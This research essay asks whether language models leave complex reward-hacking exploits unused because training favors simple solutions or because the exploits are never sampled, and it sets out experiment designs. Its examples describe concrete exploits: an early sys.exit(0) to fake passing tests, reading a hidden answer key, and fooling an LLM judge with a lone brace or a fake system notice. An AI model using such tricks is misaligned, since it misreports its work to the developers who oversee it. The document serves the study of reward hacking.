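# Are complex reward exploits disfavored or just not found? Experiments with loopholes of graded complexity

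## Why a trained model might leave an exploit unused

Reward hacking is behavior that earns an AI system a high score in training without doing the task its designer intended. It is possible because the score, or reward, is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. A flaw in that measure is a loophole, behavior that takes advantage of a loophole is an exploit, and doing the task as meant is the intended solution. Language models in training start using some exploits and leave others unused, often the more complex ones, which could happen for more than one reason.

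Suppose a model has to write a function that reads dates in a dozen formats and returns them in one standard form. The model works in a terminal, where it can open files and run commands. When it finishes, a test program runs the function on forty dates, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the test program reports a pass and 0 if it doesn't.

The model can earn the reward of 1 by writing the function. It can also use the early exit, a single added line that shuts the program down with the signal for "no errors" before any test has run. The test program checks only that signal, so it reports a pass. The model can also pass the tests by using an answer key stored on the machine, but only if it completes six steps without a mistake: list the folder above the working folder, pick out a settings file, find in it where the test program keeps its expected answers, unpack the answer file, work out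 the code that pairs each answer with its date, and write a function that looks the answers up.

Suppose that after many thousands of attempts, the model uses the early exit all the time and the answer key never, though both earn the same reward. The simplicity hypothesis is that training favors simple solutions, so a complicated exploit stays unused even when the model has tried it and been rewarded. The reachability hypothesis is that the model rarely or never got through all six steps, and nothing it was rewarded for led it there. The two are easy to confuse because an exploit that takes a long time to describe is usually also hard to find by chance.

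### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a set of probabilities, so two runs on the same task usually produce different programs. Reinforcement learning depends on this variety. The model generates many complete attempts, called rollouts, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the tokens in attempts with higher rewards more likely.

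In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "better" means better than the other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, and each gets an advantage, which Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) as how much better an action is than the average. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$,

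$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the attempt and a negative one lowers it. Some versions, such as the one in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leave out the division but still compare each attempt with the group.

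If the model makes eight attempts at the date task, and seven fail while one uses the early exit, the exploit's advantage is about +2.5 and each failure's is about −0.35. If six attempts instead solve the task honestly, one uses the early exit and one fails, the exploit's advantage drops to about +0.35. Each honest solution gets the same advantage, because the formula doesn't distinguish honest passes from dishonest ones. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model.

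Training reinforces an exploit most where honest attempts mostly fail. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on math problems with other language models judging its answers. Exploits took hold only on the hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded attempt in its group.

GRPO also applies one advantage to every token of an attempt, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes. If the model gets five steps of the answer-key exploit right but fails the sixth, and another attempt in the group passes, every token of the failed attempt becomes less likely, including those in the five correct steps. If a model explores the settings file, gives up and then solves the task honestly, that exploration can be reinforced along with the solution.

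All of this applies only to attempts that the model has made. Lyu and colleagues start from the premise that training can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it and the judge rewards it. Each of their runs had 300 training steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, or 76,800 attempts in all. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the answer key's six steps right, the complete exploit turns up on average once in a million attempts, and a run of that size has only about a 7% chance of producing it at all.

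An exploit that the model never samples can't receive an advantage itself, but it can still become more likely indirectly. All behaviors share the same weights, so reward for a shorter exploit, or for the same trick on an easier task, may carry over to it.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, because it raises the probability of each token in the examples it is given, whether or not the model would ever have written those tokens by itself. Training on twenty transcripts of the answer-key exploit would push a model toward it even if the model had almost no chance of producing such a transcript by itself. Experimenters can therefore use fine-tuning to teach a model an exploit and then observe how reinforcement learning changes its use.

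### The optimistic argument

The case for the simplicity hypothesis often starts from chatbots. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on human feedback. People rate answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. An assistant could in principle fool its raters in many elaborate ways, but it mostly just helps users. Proponents conclude that training must favor simple, intended behavior over elaborate exploits.

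Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who run a website called AI Optimists, have made most of this argument, though not all in one place. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they say that "deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise nobody could make money from it. A year earlier, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope wrote that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, "already has really strong simplicity biases". In the same essay he observes of ChatGPT that "the vast majority of ordinary conversations remain on the rails OpenAI intended". Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), quotes a passage in which the two claim that gradient descent would take apart a secret plan to kill people, because the plan's circuitry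 "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance".

It would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to Belrose and Pope, though. Pope's line about simplicity comes from a comparison of gradient descent with natural selection, and he draws no conclusion from it about reward exploits. The 2024 essay is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. In that essay, Belrose and Pope distrust simplicity arguments in general and call "simplicity" a "highly ambiguous term". The passage about the murder plot concerns circuitry that does nothing to improve the score, whereas a working exploit earns reward, so gradient descent would not obviously dismantle it.

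Their complaint about the word matters for testing the hypothesis. They point out that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely solutions short codes", then it is just another word for "likely". A simplicity hypothesis can't fail if we judge simplicity by whatever models end up doing. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay attacks, also finds discussions of simplicity too vague about both the notion itself and the sense in which training selects for it. He cites a more definite version from Evan Hubinger, the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. An experimenter can at least fix a measure like that before training starts.

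A bigger gap in the argument is that Belrose and Pope's main evidence that training favors well-behaved solutions comes from supervised learning, for instance from networks that train on 992 addition problems and then get new ones right. The correct answers are in the data from the beginning, and every rule that fits them scores well from the first step, so the network never has to find an answer by chance before it can learn from it. This evidence can show which of several available solutions training settles on, but not whether a model in reinforcement learning would ever have had the answer key available.

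### Two replies

One objection to the chatbot evidence is that the assistants may never have sampled the elaborate exploits. Pope's own account of how rewards work supports this objection. He explains the human taste for ice cream by reinforcement, and stresses that this requires "a specific step where the human eats ice cream and activates their reward circuits". Without that step, the taste doesn't form. By the same logic, an assistant that never deceived a rater in some six-step way had no chance to acquire the habit, so its good record is little evidence of what would have happened if it had. Byrnes's opinion in 2023 was that most of an assistant's inclinations come from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that training on human feedback only adjusts them, which would mean the good record reflects pretraining more than the reward. Reinforcement learning against automatic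 checkers has since become a standard way to train reasoning, which gives models a different kind of reward in which to find loopholes.

Pope might answer with the reason he gives for why alignment differs from computer security: "There's usually no adversarial intelligence cleverly trying to find any possible flaws". That is true, but a model can still learn an exploit if random variation among its attempts produces one and the checker accepts it.

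Another reply is that the exploit is sometimes the simpler solution. The early exit takes one line of code, fewer than a working date parser. In a starker case from Lyu and colleagues, one judge marked a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of the problems they tried it on. Before training, their model solved about 17% of the hard problems honestly. By any reasonable measure, "{" is simpler than a solved math problem. Where loopholes like this exist, a preference for simplicity favors the exploit, contrary to the optimist's argument.

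Without any preparation, the model gave that judge only five answers of the exploiting kinds in 76,800 attempts, and no exploit took hold. These exploits were about as simple as one can imagine, and the judge would have rewarded several of them highly, so a preference for simplicity can't explain why the model didn't use them. When the team first fine-tuned the model on examples of the exploits, one or more took hold in 12 of 33 runs, all of them on hard problems. The experiment used one small model with 1.5 billion parameters and included nothing like a six-step exploit, so it can't rule out a preference against complicated ones. It does show that a model can leave a loophole unused simply for lack of trying it.

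### What hangs on the answer

If training persistently favors simple solutions, it should do so for stronger models too. They would sometimes find the answer key and receive the reward, but still end up using a shorter solution. A developer could then focus on closing the short loopholes.

If the model merely failed to find the answer key, the protection lasts only as long as the search stays poor. If the chance of getting each of the six steps right rises from one in ten to one in two, the complete exploit goes from once in a million attempts to once in 64, or 1,200 times in a run of 76,800 attempts. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold after between 234 and 804 rewarded occurrences. Those exploits were much simpler, and the comparison is rough, but a model that looked safe could be followed by an unsafe one even if the reward stayed the same.

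In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra discusses whether a powerful model would "play the training game", that is, do whatever earns reward. She puts the burden of proof on people who expect that it won't, because they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best score. She would want to see researchers guess such a shortfall correctly many times before she relied on it. The simplicity hypothesis is a guess of this kind, and it is fairly easy to test.

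A test also has to exclude two other explanations. The first is that the model may be unable to carry out the exploit. If it can't unpack the file or work out how answers pair with dates, it will fail however often it tries, and its failure isn't evidence about preferences or search. A comment under Belrose and Pope's essay similarly argues that GPT-2, an early language model, couldn't deceive effectively or plan long-term, so we shouldn't conclude much from its honesty. To test for inability, researchers can give the model all six steps, tell it to follow them, and see whether it gets the reward. If it succeeds, inability doesn't explain why it never uses the exploit unprompted.

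A model may also leave an exploit unused because it was trained to refuse. Reading a hidden answer key looks like cheating, and companies train their assistants against behavior that looks like cheating. Pope mentions in a footnote that ChatGPT became much harder to jailbreak (to trick into breaking its rules) after OpenAI trained it against the tricks people had used. In a log of attempts, a refusal is hard to distinguish from a failure of search, because the exploit is missing either way. But if the model is refusing, better search alone wouldn't bring the exploit back, while training that weakened the refusal might. An experimenter can separate the two causes by comparing the model with a version from before the refusal training, or by using a harmless loophole, such as an arbitrary formatting rule that earns full marks, which gives the model nothing to refuse.

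## What each explanation predicts

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out inability and refusal, and the model still never uses the answer key. The reachability hypothesis then makes a quantitative prediction, because the chance of finding an exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how many attempts the model gets.

### The arithmetic of discovery

Let $p$ be the exploit's propensity, the share of rollouts in which the starting model produces it. A single rollout misses the exploit with probability $1-p$. If training generates $N$ rollouts at each of $T$ steps, and $p$ stays the same throughout, the chance that the model never samples the exploit is

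$$(1-p)^{NT}$$

and the expected number of occurrences is $pNT$. For the 76,800 rollouts in a run by Lyu and colleagues, 256 at each step, this gives the following.

| Propensity | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 7% |

It takes about $3/p$ rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once. For the one-in-a-million exploit, that is about three million rollouts, or about 11,700 steps at 256 rollouts each.

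The formula fits real data reasonably well. Before training, 19 of 174,760 answers from the model Lyu and colleagues used fell into one of their 14 families of exploits. At that rate, a full run should contain about eight such answers, which is close to the five that appeared in the unseeded run.

Sampling an exploit once is usually not enough for it to take hold, though. The exploits in those experiments took hold only after 234 or more rewarded occurrences, so one that turns up 77 times probably wouldn't either.

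The propensity also changes during training. When honest solutions earn reward, they gain probability, and that probability has to come from somewhere. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of attempts at one task changes the model without containing a particular rare, rewarded behavior. If an attempt earns reward with probability $\mu$, and does so through the rare behavior with probability $\tau$, the chance for a group of $N$ attempts is

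$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the behavior is missing from the group. The other two remove groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, since the model learns nothing from them. With $\mu$ at 50% and $\tau$ at 1%, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 256. Groups of eight, a common size, are therefore close to the worst case for a rare exploit. Plyusov and colleagues also show that a rewarded behavior missing from the group can become less likely even as the model's total chance of reward rises.

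So the formula with a fixed $p$ can overestimate the chance of discovery. It can also underestimate it, if reward for a related, easier exploit raises $p$ during training. An experimenter using the formula should remeasure the propensity at several points in training.

### When "complex" just means "rare"

In information theory, the code with the shortest average length for a set of outputs gives an output of probability $p$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so rarer outputs get longer codewords. An output with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10 bits, and one with a one-in-a-million chance takes about 20. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so anyone with access to those probabilities can compute a whole program's code length by adding up the bits for its tokens.

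If we measure complexity this way, calling an exploit complex adds nothing to calling it rare. Each step of the answer-key exploit has a one-in-ten chance, which is 3.3 bits, so the six steps total 20 bits, which is another way of writing "one in a million". Belrose and Pope made the same complaint about the word "simple".

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this "trivial simplicity". His example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" starts at about 50% probability and needs one bit of evidence, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts much lower and needs more. Calling the vaguer hypothesis simpler would only mean that it was more probable to begin with. Occam's razor is the separate claim that hypotheses which are simpler by some independent measure tend to be more probable, and it could be false.

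Carlsmith has the same worry about the Levin bound, a theorem people cite as a reason to expect neural networks to favor simple functions. In the summary he read, the argument builds its code from the network's own starting probabilities, so it would work equally well for any probabilities. He finds more substance in experiments that measure complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, a relative of the method used in zip files. Those experiments found that networks with random weights implement simpler functions more often. The compression method doesn't depend on the network, so the experiments could have found the opposite.

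Even that finding doesn't support the simplicity hypothesis, because it concerns what a network tends to do before training. If a preference for simplicity makes a complicated exploit improbable at the start, then the exploit is missing because the model rarely samples it, which is the reachability hypothesis.

Published work on reward hacking sometimes doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) concludes that hacking emerges when exploits are "simpler than honest solutions under the agent's effective search process". Its evidence is that AI agents exploited more when the honest task got harder (more steps, more data, tighter budgets) and the available exploits stayed the same. The agents may have done so because the exploit was now the simpler option, or because they failed at the honest task and then tried other things, and the phrase "under the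 agent's effective search process" covers both possibilities.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) has the same ambiguity in a cleaner setting. Models played the word game Wordle on a machine where a file contained the solution, at six levels of concealment, from unhidden to encrypted and buried in a dense tree of folders. The hack rate fell steadily with each level. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Both hypotheses predict this decline, because encrypting the file makes the exploit longer to describe and burying it makes the exploit harder to find. The experiment also didn't train the models on the game, so it measured their propensity to hack but not how training would affect it.

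An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring description length with a code chosen in advance, independently of the model's probabilities, and measuring propensity separately by sampling. The two measurements can differ widely. For example, "Put the word walrus in the first comment" is a short rule that a coding model would almost never follow by accident, while many models will readily produce a standard software license hundreds of words long. An experimenter could test whether length matters apart from rarity by using a reward checker with a flaw that rewards either behavior.

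The experimenter must also choose how to measure complexity. Carlsmith considers both code length and the number of parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm, and the two measures could rank a pair of exploits differently. Code length also depends on the programming language. Carlsmith doubts that this is always harmless, although theorists often dismiss it because switching languages adds at most a constant. For exploits that take one to ten lines of code, that constant could easily be larger than the differences the experimenter wants to measure.

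### How a common exploit beats a rare one

Training can leave a rare exploit behind even after the model has sampled it, without any preference for short exploits. To see how, treat each complete behavior as one option on a list. (Real models assemble behavior from thousands of tokens, so this is a simplification.) The model has a score for each option $i$, called a logit and written $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

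$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out the effect of a single attempt. If the model picks option $c$ and gets advantage $A$, the logit of $c$ changes by $\eta(1-p_c)A$ and the logit of every other option $o$ changes by $-\eta p_o A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Averaging over everything the model might have picked gives the expected change in the logit of option $i$:

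$$\eta \, p_i \, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the advantage, the option's reward minus the model's average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) has the same product of probability and advantage. The probability appears because the model learns from an option only as often as it picks that option.

Suppose two exploits each earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. One exploit starts with a probability of 1% and the other with 0.1%. The average reward is 0.011, so both exploits have an advantage of 0.989. But the common exploit's logit rises at a rate proportional to 0.00989, while the rare one's rises at a rate proportional to 0.000989, which is ten times slower. The difference in speed grows as the common exploit becomes more common.

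Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put this in a theorem. The logarithm of the ratio between two options changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If both exploits earn the same reward, we can solve this exactly. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the values of $e^{z}$ for the common and the rare exploit, scaled to start at 0.01 and 0.001. Then $1/w_2 - 1/w_1$ stays at 900 throughout training. When $w_1$ has grown tenfold, the ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ has risen from 10 to 91, and when $w_1$ has grown a hundredfold, the ratio is 901. In total, $w_2$ grows by at most about 11%.

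This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the exploits. If the long exploit started at 1% and the short one at 0.1%, the long one would win by the same margin. The short exploit usually starts out more common, so an observer who saw only such cases could easily mistake its head start for a preference for short exploits.

Something like this happens in real models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Each problem had several correct answers, all worth the same reward. For a model with three billion parameters, the correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and afterwards as few as 22. In one graph-coloring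 problem with six valid answers, nearly all the model's correct answers ended up the same. Each answer is a choice of colors for the same set of points, so that one was probably not much simpler than the others. D'Aliberti and colleagues also prove, in an idealized version of training, that a pass-or-fail reward does not inherently favor concentrating on fewer solutions, and that as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of turning up and its expected effect on the weights approach zero.

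An exploit that starts out more common can displace one that is rewarded more often. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the judge accepted one exploit 61% of the time and a rarer one 90% of the time. The more common exploit took over first, and the rarer one disappeared from the model's answers and didn't come back. In three similar runs, the rarer exploit still appeared occasionally and later overtook the more common one.

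#### With a penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training setups add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

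where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of output $y$ before and after training, and $R(y)$ is its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution in a few lines. Differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, require the probabilities to add up to 1, set the result to zero and rearrange:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

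If two exploits earn equal reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The exploits that started at 1% and 0.1% end at roughly 90.5% and 9%, and about 0.4% is left for everything else. Changing $\beta$ changes those percentages, but the ratio stays 10 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, because people sometimes hope that a weaker penalty will help improbable solutions catch up with probable ones.

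A preference for short exploits would shift this ratio toward the shorter one, but the ratio may also shift without such a preference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small and the model can't represent the ideal solution exactly, training tends to collapse onto a few rewarded outputs. So if the short exploit had a head start, a change in the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 isn't evidence of a preference for simplicity. It would be much more informative if the short exploit started behind and caught up.

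### Reading the results

The table lists five results that an experiment with planted loopholes might produce. "Exposure" is the share of rollouts that contain the exploit and earn its reward, which equals propensity times acceptance rate. "Onset" is the training step at which the exploit's frequency first passes a threshold.

| Result | Favors | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Onset follows exposure alone, whatever the exploit's length | Reachability | The exploits may all be too short for length to matter |
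| Longer exploits start later at equal exposure | Simplicity | Practice may improve some exploits faster than others |
| The model learns an exploit when it is alone, but a shorter one with equal pay displaces it | Simplicity, if both start equally common | The shorter exploit may have a head start |
| The model never uses an exploit unaided, but goes on using it after brief seeding | Reachability | The habit may simply be left over from seeding |
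| Deeper exploits appear in order as rollouts increase | Reachability | Longer training or a larger model may produce the same order |

Lyu and colleagues found that onset came earlier roughly in proportion to exposure, but their exploits were all a few words or symbols long, apart from a string of random characters. The pattern would count strongly against the simplicity hypothesis only if it held across a wide range of lengths. Testing this also requires repeated runs, because onset can vary considerably between runs with identical settings, as *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found. In that study, a model that hacked more often at the start could also take longer to reach the point where half its rollouts were hacks. If a long exploit starts 40 steps after a short one in a single pair of runs, the difference may be due to chance.

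Equal exposure at the start doesn't guarantee equal conditions later. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compared two rewards. One was given only when a checker confirmed the model's counterexample, and the other was given at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Their expected values were equal at first, but training could lead to opposite outcomes. Only the checked reward can grow as the model gets better at finding counterexamples. Long and short exploits could differ in the same way. If the model keeps failing one of the six steps needed to get the answer key, that exploit will yield less reward per attempt than a one-line exploit that the model performs perfectly after a little practice.

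Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons simplicity might matter. It might contribute to reward, or training might select for it in addition to reward. If the short exploit wins because the model fails at the long one a third of the time, its advantage comes from reward. A fairer comparison would match the two exploits on average reward per attempt throughout training. Only an advantage that remains after this matching would show that training selects for simplicity in addition to reward.

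An experiment that pits two exploits directly against each other can control for starting probability by running the contest twice, with one exploit starting at 1% and the other at 0.1%, and then swapping them. If the exploit that starts at 1% wins both times, the arithmetic in the previous section is enough to explain the result. If the short exploit wins both times, that is good evidence for a preference. A single contest between exploits meant to start out equally common would be weaker evidence, because small differences in starting probability tend to grow.

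Seeding also needs a comparison run, because a model fine-tuned on examples of the answer-key exploit would keep using it for a while even if reinforcement learning had no effect. The experimenter should therefore train a second copy of the seeded model with the loophole closed. If the exploit spreads when the loophole is open and fades when it is closed, reward is sustaining it. If it fades in both runs, that supports the simplicity hypothesis, though perhaps only weakly, because the exploit can fade just from starting out rare. For example, if honest solutions make up 90% of attempts and the exploit 4%, the exploit can dwindle even though both earn the same reward.

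#### More rollouts, or a bigger model

Reachability makes a fairly precise prediction for the last row of the table. If each step of an exploit has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, an exploit with $d$ steps turns up once in $10^d$ rollouts, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about $3 \times 10^d$ rollouts. That is 30,000 rollouts for four steps, 300,000 for five and three million for six. Each additional step multiplies the number of rollouts needed by ten, regardless of how long the code is at each step.

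A preference for simplicity could produce the same order if it slows down the learning of complicated exploits. Training for more updates gives the model more rollouts, but it also gives slow learning more time, so it's better to increase the number of rollouts per update and keep the number of updates the same. Another useful check is to compare two exploits that require the same number of steps but have very different description lengths. If only search matters, they should appear at about the same point in training.

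The evidence gets much weaker when the experimenter also switches to a larger model. Raising the chance of each step from 10% to 20% makes a six-step exploit 64 times as common, so a run of 76,800 rollouts contains about five instead of probably none. A modest gain in skill can therefore look the same as a 64-fold increase in search. A larger model may also be able to carry out a step that the smaller one couldn't, may have had different refusal training, and may solve more tasks honestly, which lowers the advantage of any exploit. If training does favor simple solutions, the strength of that bias could also differ between the two models.

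A larger model doesn't necessarily search more widely, either. D'Aliberti and colleagues gave 128 graph-coloring problems to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. All 1,024 of its answers were correct, but eight answers to the same problem contained on average only 1.16 different colorings. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, about 500 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. If a strong model's answers vary this little, a rare exploit could be even rarer in it than in a weaker model. So when a deep exploit appears in a larger model, something has changed, but we'd need to know the exploit's propensity in both models to identify what.

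### Two ways to be out of reach

So far, "unreachable" has mostly meant that the model never samples the exploit. An exploit can also be unreachable when the model samples part or even all of it, but the reward gives no signal that leads to the full rule.

In the answer key example, if the model has a one in ten chance of taking each step, it completes the first two in about one rollout in a hundred, or 768 times in a run. It lists the folder and opens the settings file, then does something else. These two steps earn no reward by themselves, so training doesn't make the third more likely.

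If each step instead earns slightly more reward than the last, the model needs about ten tries to find the first step, training makes that step reliable, and the model then needs about ten more to find the next. Ignoring the practice needed in between, six steps take about 60 attempts instead of a million. The two exploits could have the same description length and number of steps, yet differ enormously in how easy they are to reach.

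Rewarding part of an exploit can also teach the wrong thing. Suppose the test program gave partial credit for each date, and the model once copied one correct answer from the file. Training would make the model more likely to give that answer for that date, but the full exploit is a function that looks up all forty. In the extreme case, a partly correct rule scores no better than guessing. An example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

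Lyu and colleagues saw a related failure with complete exploits. On easy problems, some exploits began with as many as 9.4 rewarded occurrences per step, or about 2,800 over a run at that rate, but didn't become common. The vulnerable judges were already accepting 61% to 67% of the model's answers to those problems, so an accepted exploit gained little over the group average, and an exploit accepted less often than average became less common. On hard problems, the team predicted that a fake system notice telling the judge to pass the answer would replace the leading exploit once they blocked it. The notice didn't become more common, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time and the model's ordinary answers 26% of the time. Instead, the leading exploit was replaced by a boast about "advanced algorithms", which the judge accepted 61% of the time.

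An exploit supports the simplicity hypothesis only if the model does not adopt it even though it earned clearly more than the model's average attempt, and did so often enough to matter. Someone who checked only whether the model had tried these exploits and received the reward would have wrongly blamed their failure on a preference for simplicity, even though nearly all of them were very simple.

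An experimenter can usually distinguish the two kinds of unreachability from the logs of a training run. If the full exploit never occurs and its early steps are also rare, the model needs more rollouts, a hint or seeding. If the early steps occur hundreds of times without becoming more frequent, extra rollouts may only produce more fragments. The experimenter can then reward each completed step in a separate run and see whether the model learns the rest.

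## Grading exploits by description length and search depth

For tests like these, an experimenter must grade each exploit before training starts. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the rule the exploit follows. Search depth is the number of correct steps a model must take before the exploit yields any reward, together with the number of options at each step. Each quantity has several measures, all of which can mislead.

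### How long is an exploit?

In theory, an exploit's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that no program can compute this number for every string. An experimenter can only report the shortest program found so far, and a twelve-line exploit moves down the scale if somebody later finds a three-line version.

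The choice of programming language also matters for exploits this short. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls the difference between languages irrelevant for long enough strings, but *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that with small samples, the choice between hypotheses may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

Counting tokens is easier, but a common word is often a single token while a random string of the same length takes several, so the count partly measures how common the text is. Compressed size overstates the length of short exploits because the compression program gzip adds 18 bytes to every file. For example, `sys.exit(0)`, the eleven characters that produce the early exit in Python, comes out at about 31 bytes. Compressors also miss patterns that their designers didn't plan for. Gzip finds no pattern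 in the first thousand digits of pi, though a short program can print them.

Description length is clearest when the experimenter draws the loophole's rule at random. Specifying one of 1,024 equally likely rules takes 10 bits. This only works for artificial loopholes, because an answer file that somebody forgot to delete doesn't come from a list of equally likely mistakes.

### Long exploits that the model already knows

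None of these measures fully accounts for what a model learned in pretraining, which can make even a long text, such as a software license, easy to produce.

Shift ciphers are an example in which the rules have equal length. Every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the whole rule is one number between 1 and 25, which takes less than five bits. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on decoding such messages. The model got 21% right when the shift was 13 and none at any other shift. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle answers and spoilers, so the model had probably seen far more examples of it.

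*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the same ciphers because they separate a task's complexity from how often it occurs online. It counts larger shifts as more complex because they take more intermediate steps. By that measure, a shift of 13 is harder than a shift of 2, but GPT-3.5 could decode only the shift of 13. Newer models may well decode all of them, but an experimenter who judges an exploit's difficulty by its length could make the same kind of mistake about a newer model.

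Familiarity is also hard to estimate without access to a model's training data. *Embers of Autoregression* counted shifts in C4, a collection of web text, and found that 13 was by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13. One explanation the paper offers is that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents.

An experimenter can check a particular exploit with a measure from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), which is based on the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text exactly. If the prompt is shorter than the text, the model counts as having memorized the text. An exploit that gzip can barely compress still has a short description for a model that outputs it in full from a five-token prompt.

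### How deep is the search?

The simplest measure is the number of possible action sequences. If an exploit takes $d$ steps and there are $b$ options at each, a random search gets every step right once in $b^d$ attempts on average. But this number depends on what counts as a step and what counts as an option. Suppose the solution to a task is in one of 1,000 folders, which the designer arranged in three levels with ten choices at each. A model that picks folders at random finds the right one once in 1,000 tries on average. A script that opens every folder in turn always finds it within 1,110 actions, and a model that knows the `find` command can do it with one line.

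Random search can also make an exploit look harder to find than it is. If the searcher picks from all the tokens a model could write, even `sys.exit(0)` looks practically impossible to find, and so does every honest solution. The result depends mostly on which actions the experimenter lets the searcher choose from.

Sampling the starting model avoids this problem, because the options come from the model itself. It also gives useful forecasts. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit and predicted beforehand which would win instead. They predicted three of the four winners correctly using propensity and acceptance rate together, but none using acceptance rate alone. Propensity also falls when the model is unfamiliar with an exploit, refuses to use it or can't carry it out, so it isn't a pure measure of search depth.

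It also takes a lot of compute to measure for rare exploits, so the research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which needs less. It started the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, let the model continue, and then scaled each success down according to how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling found exploits in about three attempts in 10,000, while importance sampling estimated three in a billion. Most of the early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in exploiting code, and openings about cheating did not capture these cases.

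It therefore makes sense to report both the depth the designer built in and the model's propensity. If a loophole designed to take a million attempts turns up in one attempt out of fifty, the designer has overlooked a shortcut.

### Four combinations

Description length and search depth usually rise together, but they don't have to. The table shows loopholes for each combination of the two in the date-reading task from the beginning.

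| | Shallow search | Deep search |
|---|---|---|
| **Short rule** | The test program checks only the exit signal, so one added line earns a pass. | The test program gives up and reports a pass after six crashes in a row. Any other command resets the count. |
| **Long rule** | The answer key has forty unrelated typing errors, and the test program pays for each date separately. | The answer key has the same forty errors, but the test program pays only if all forty answers match. |

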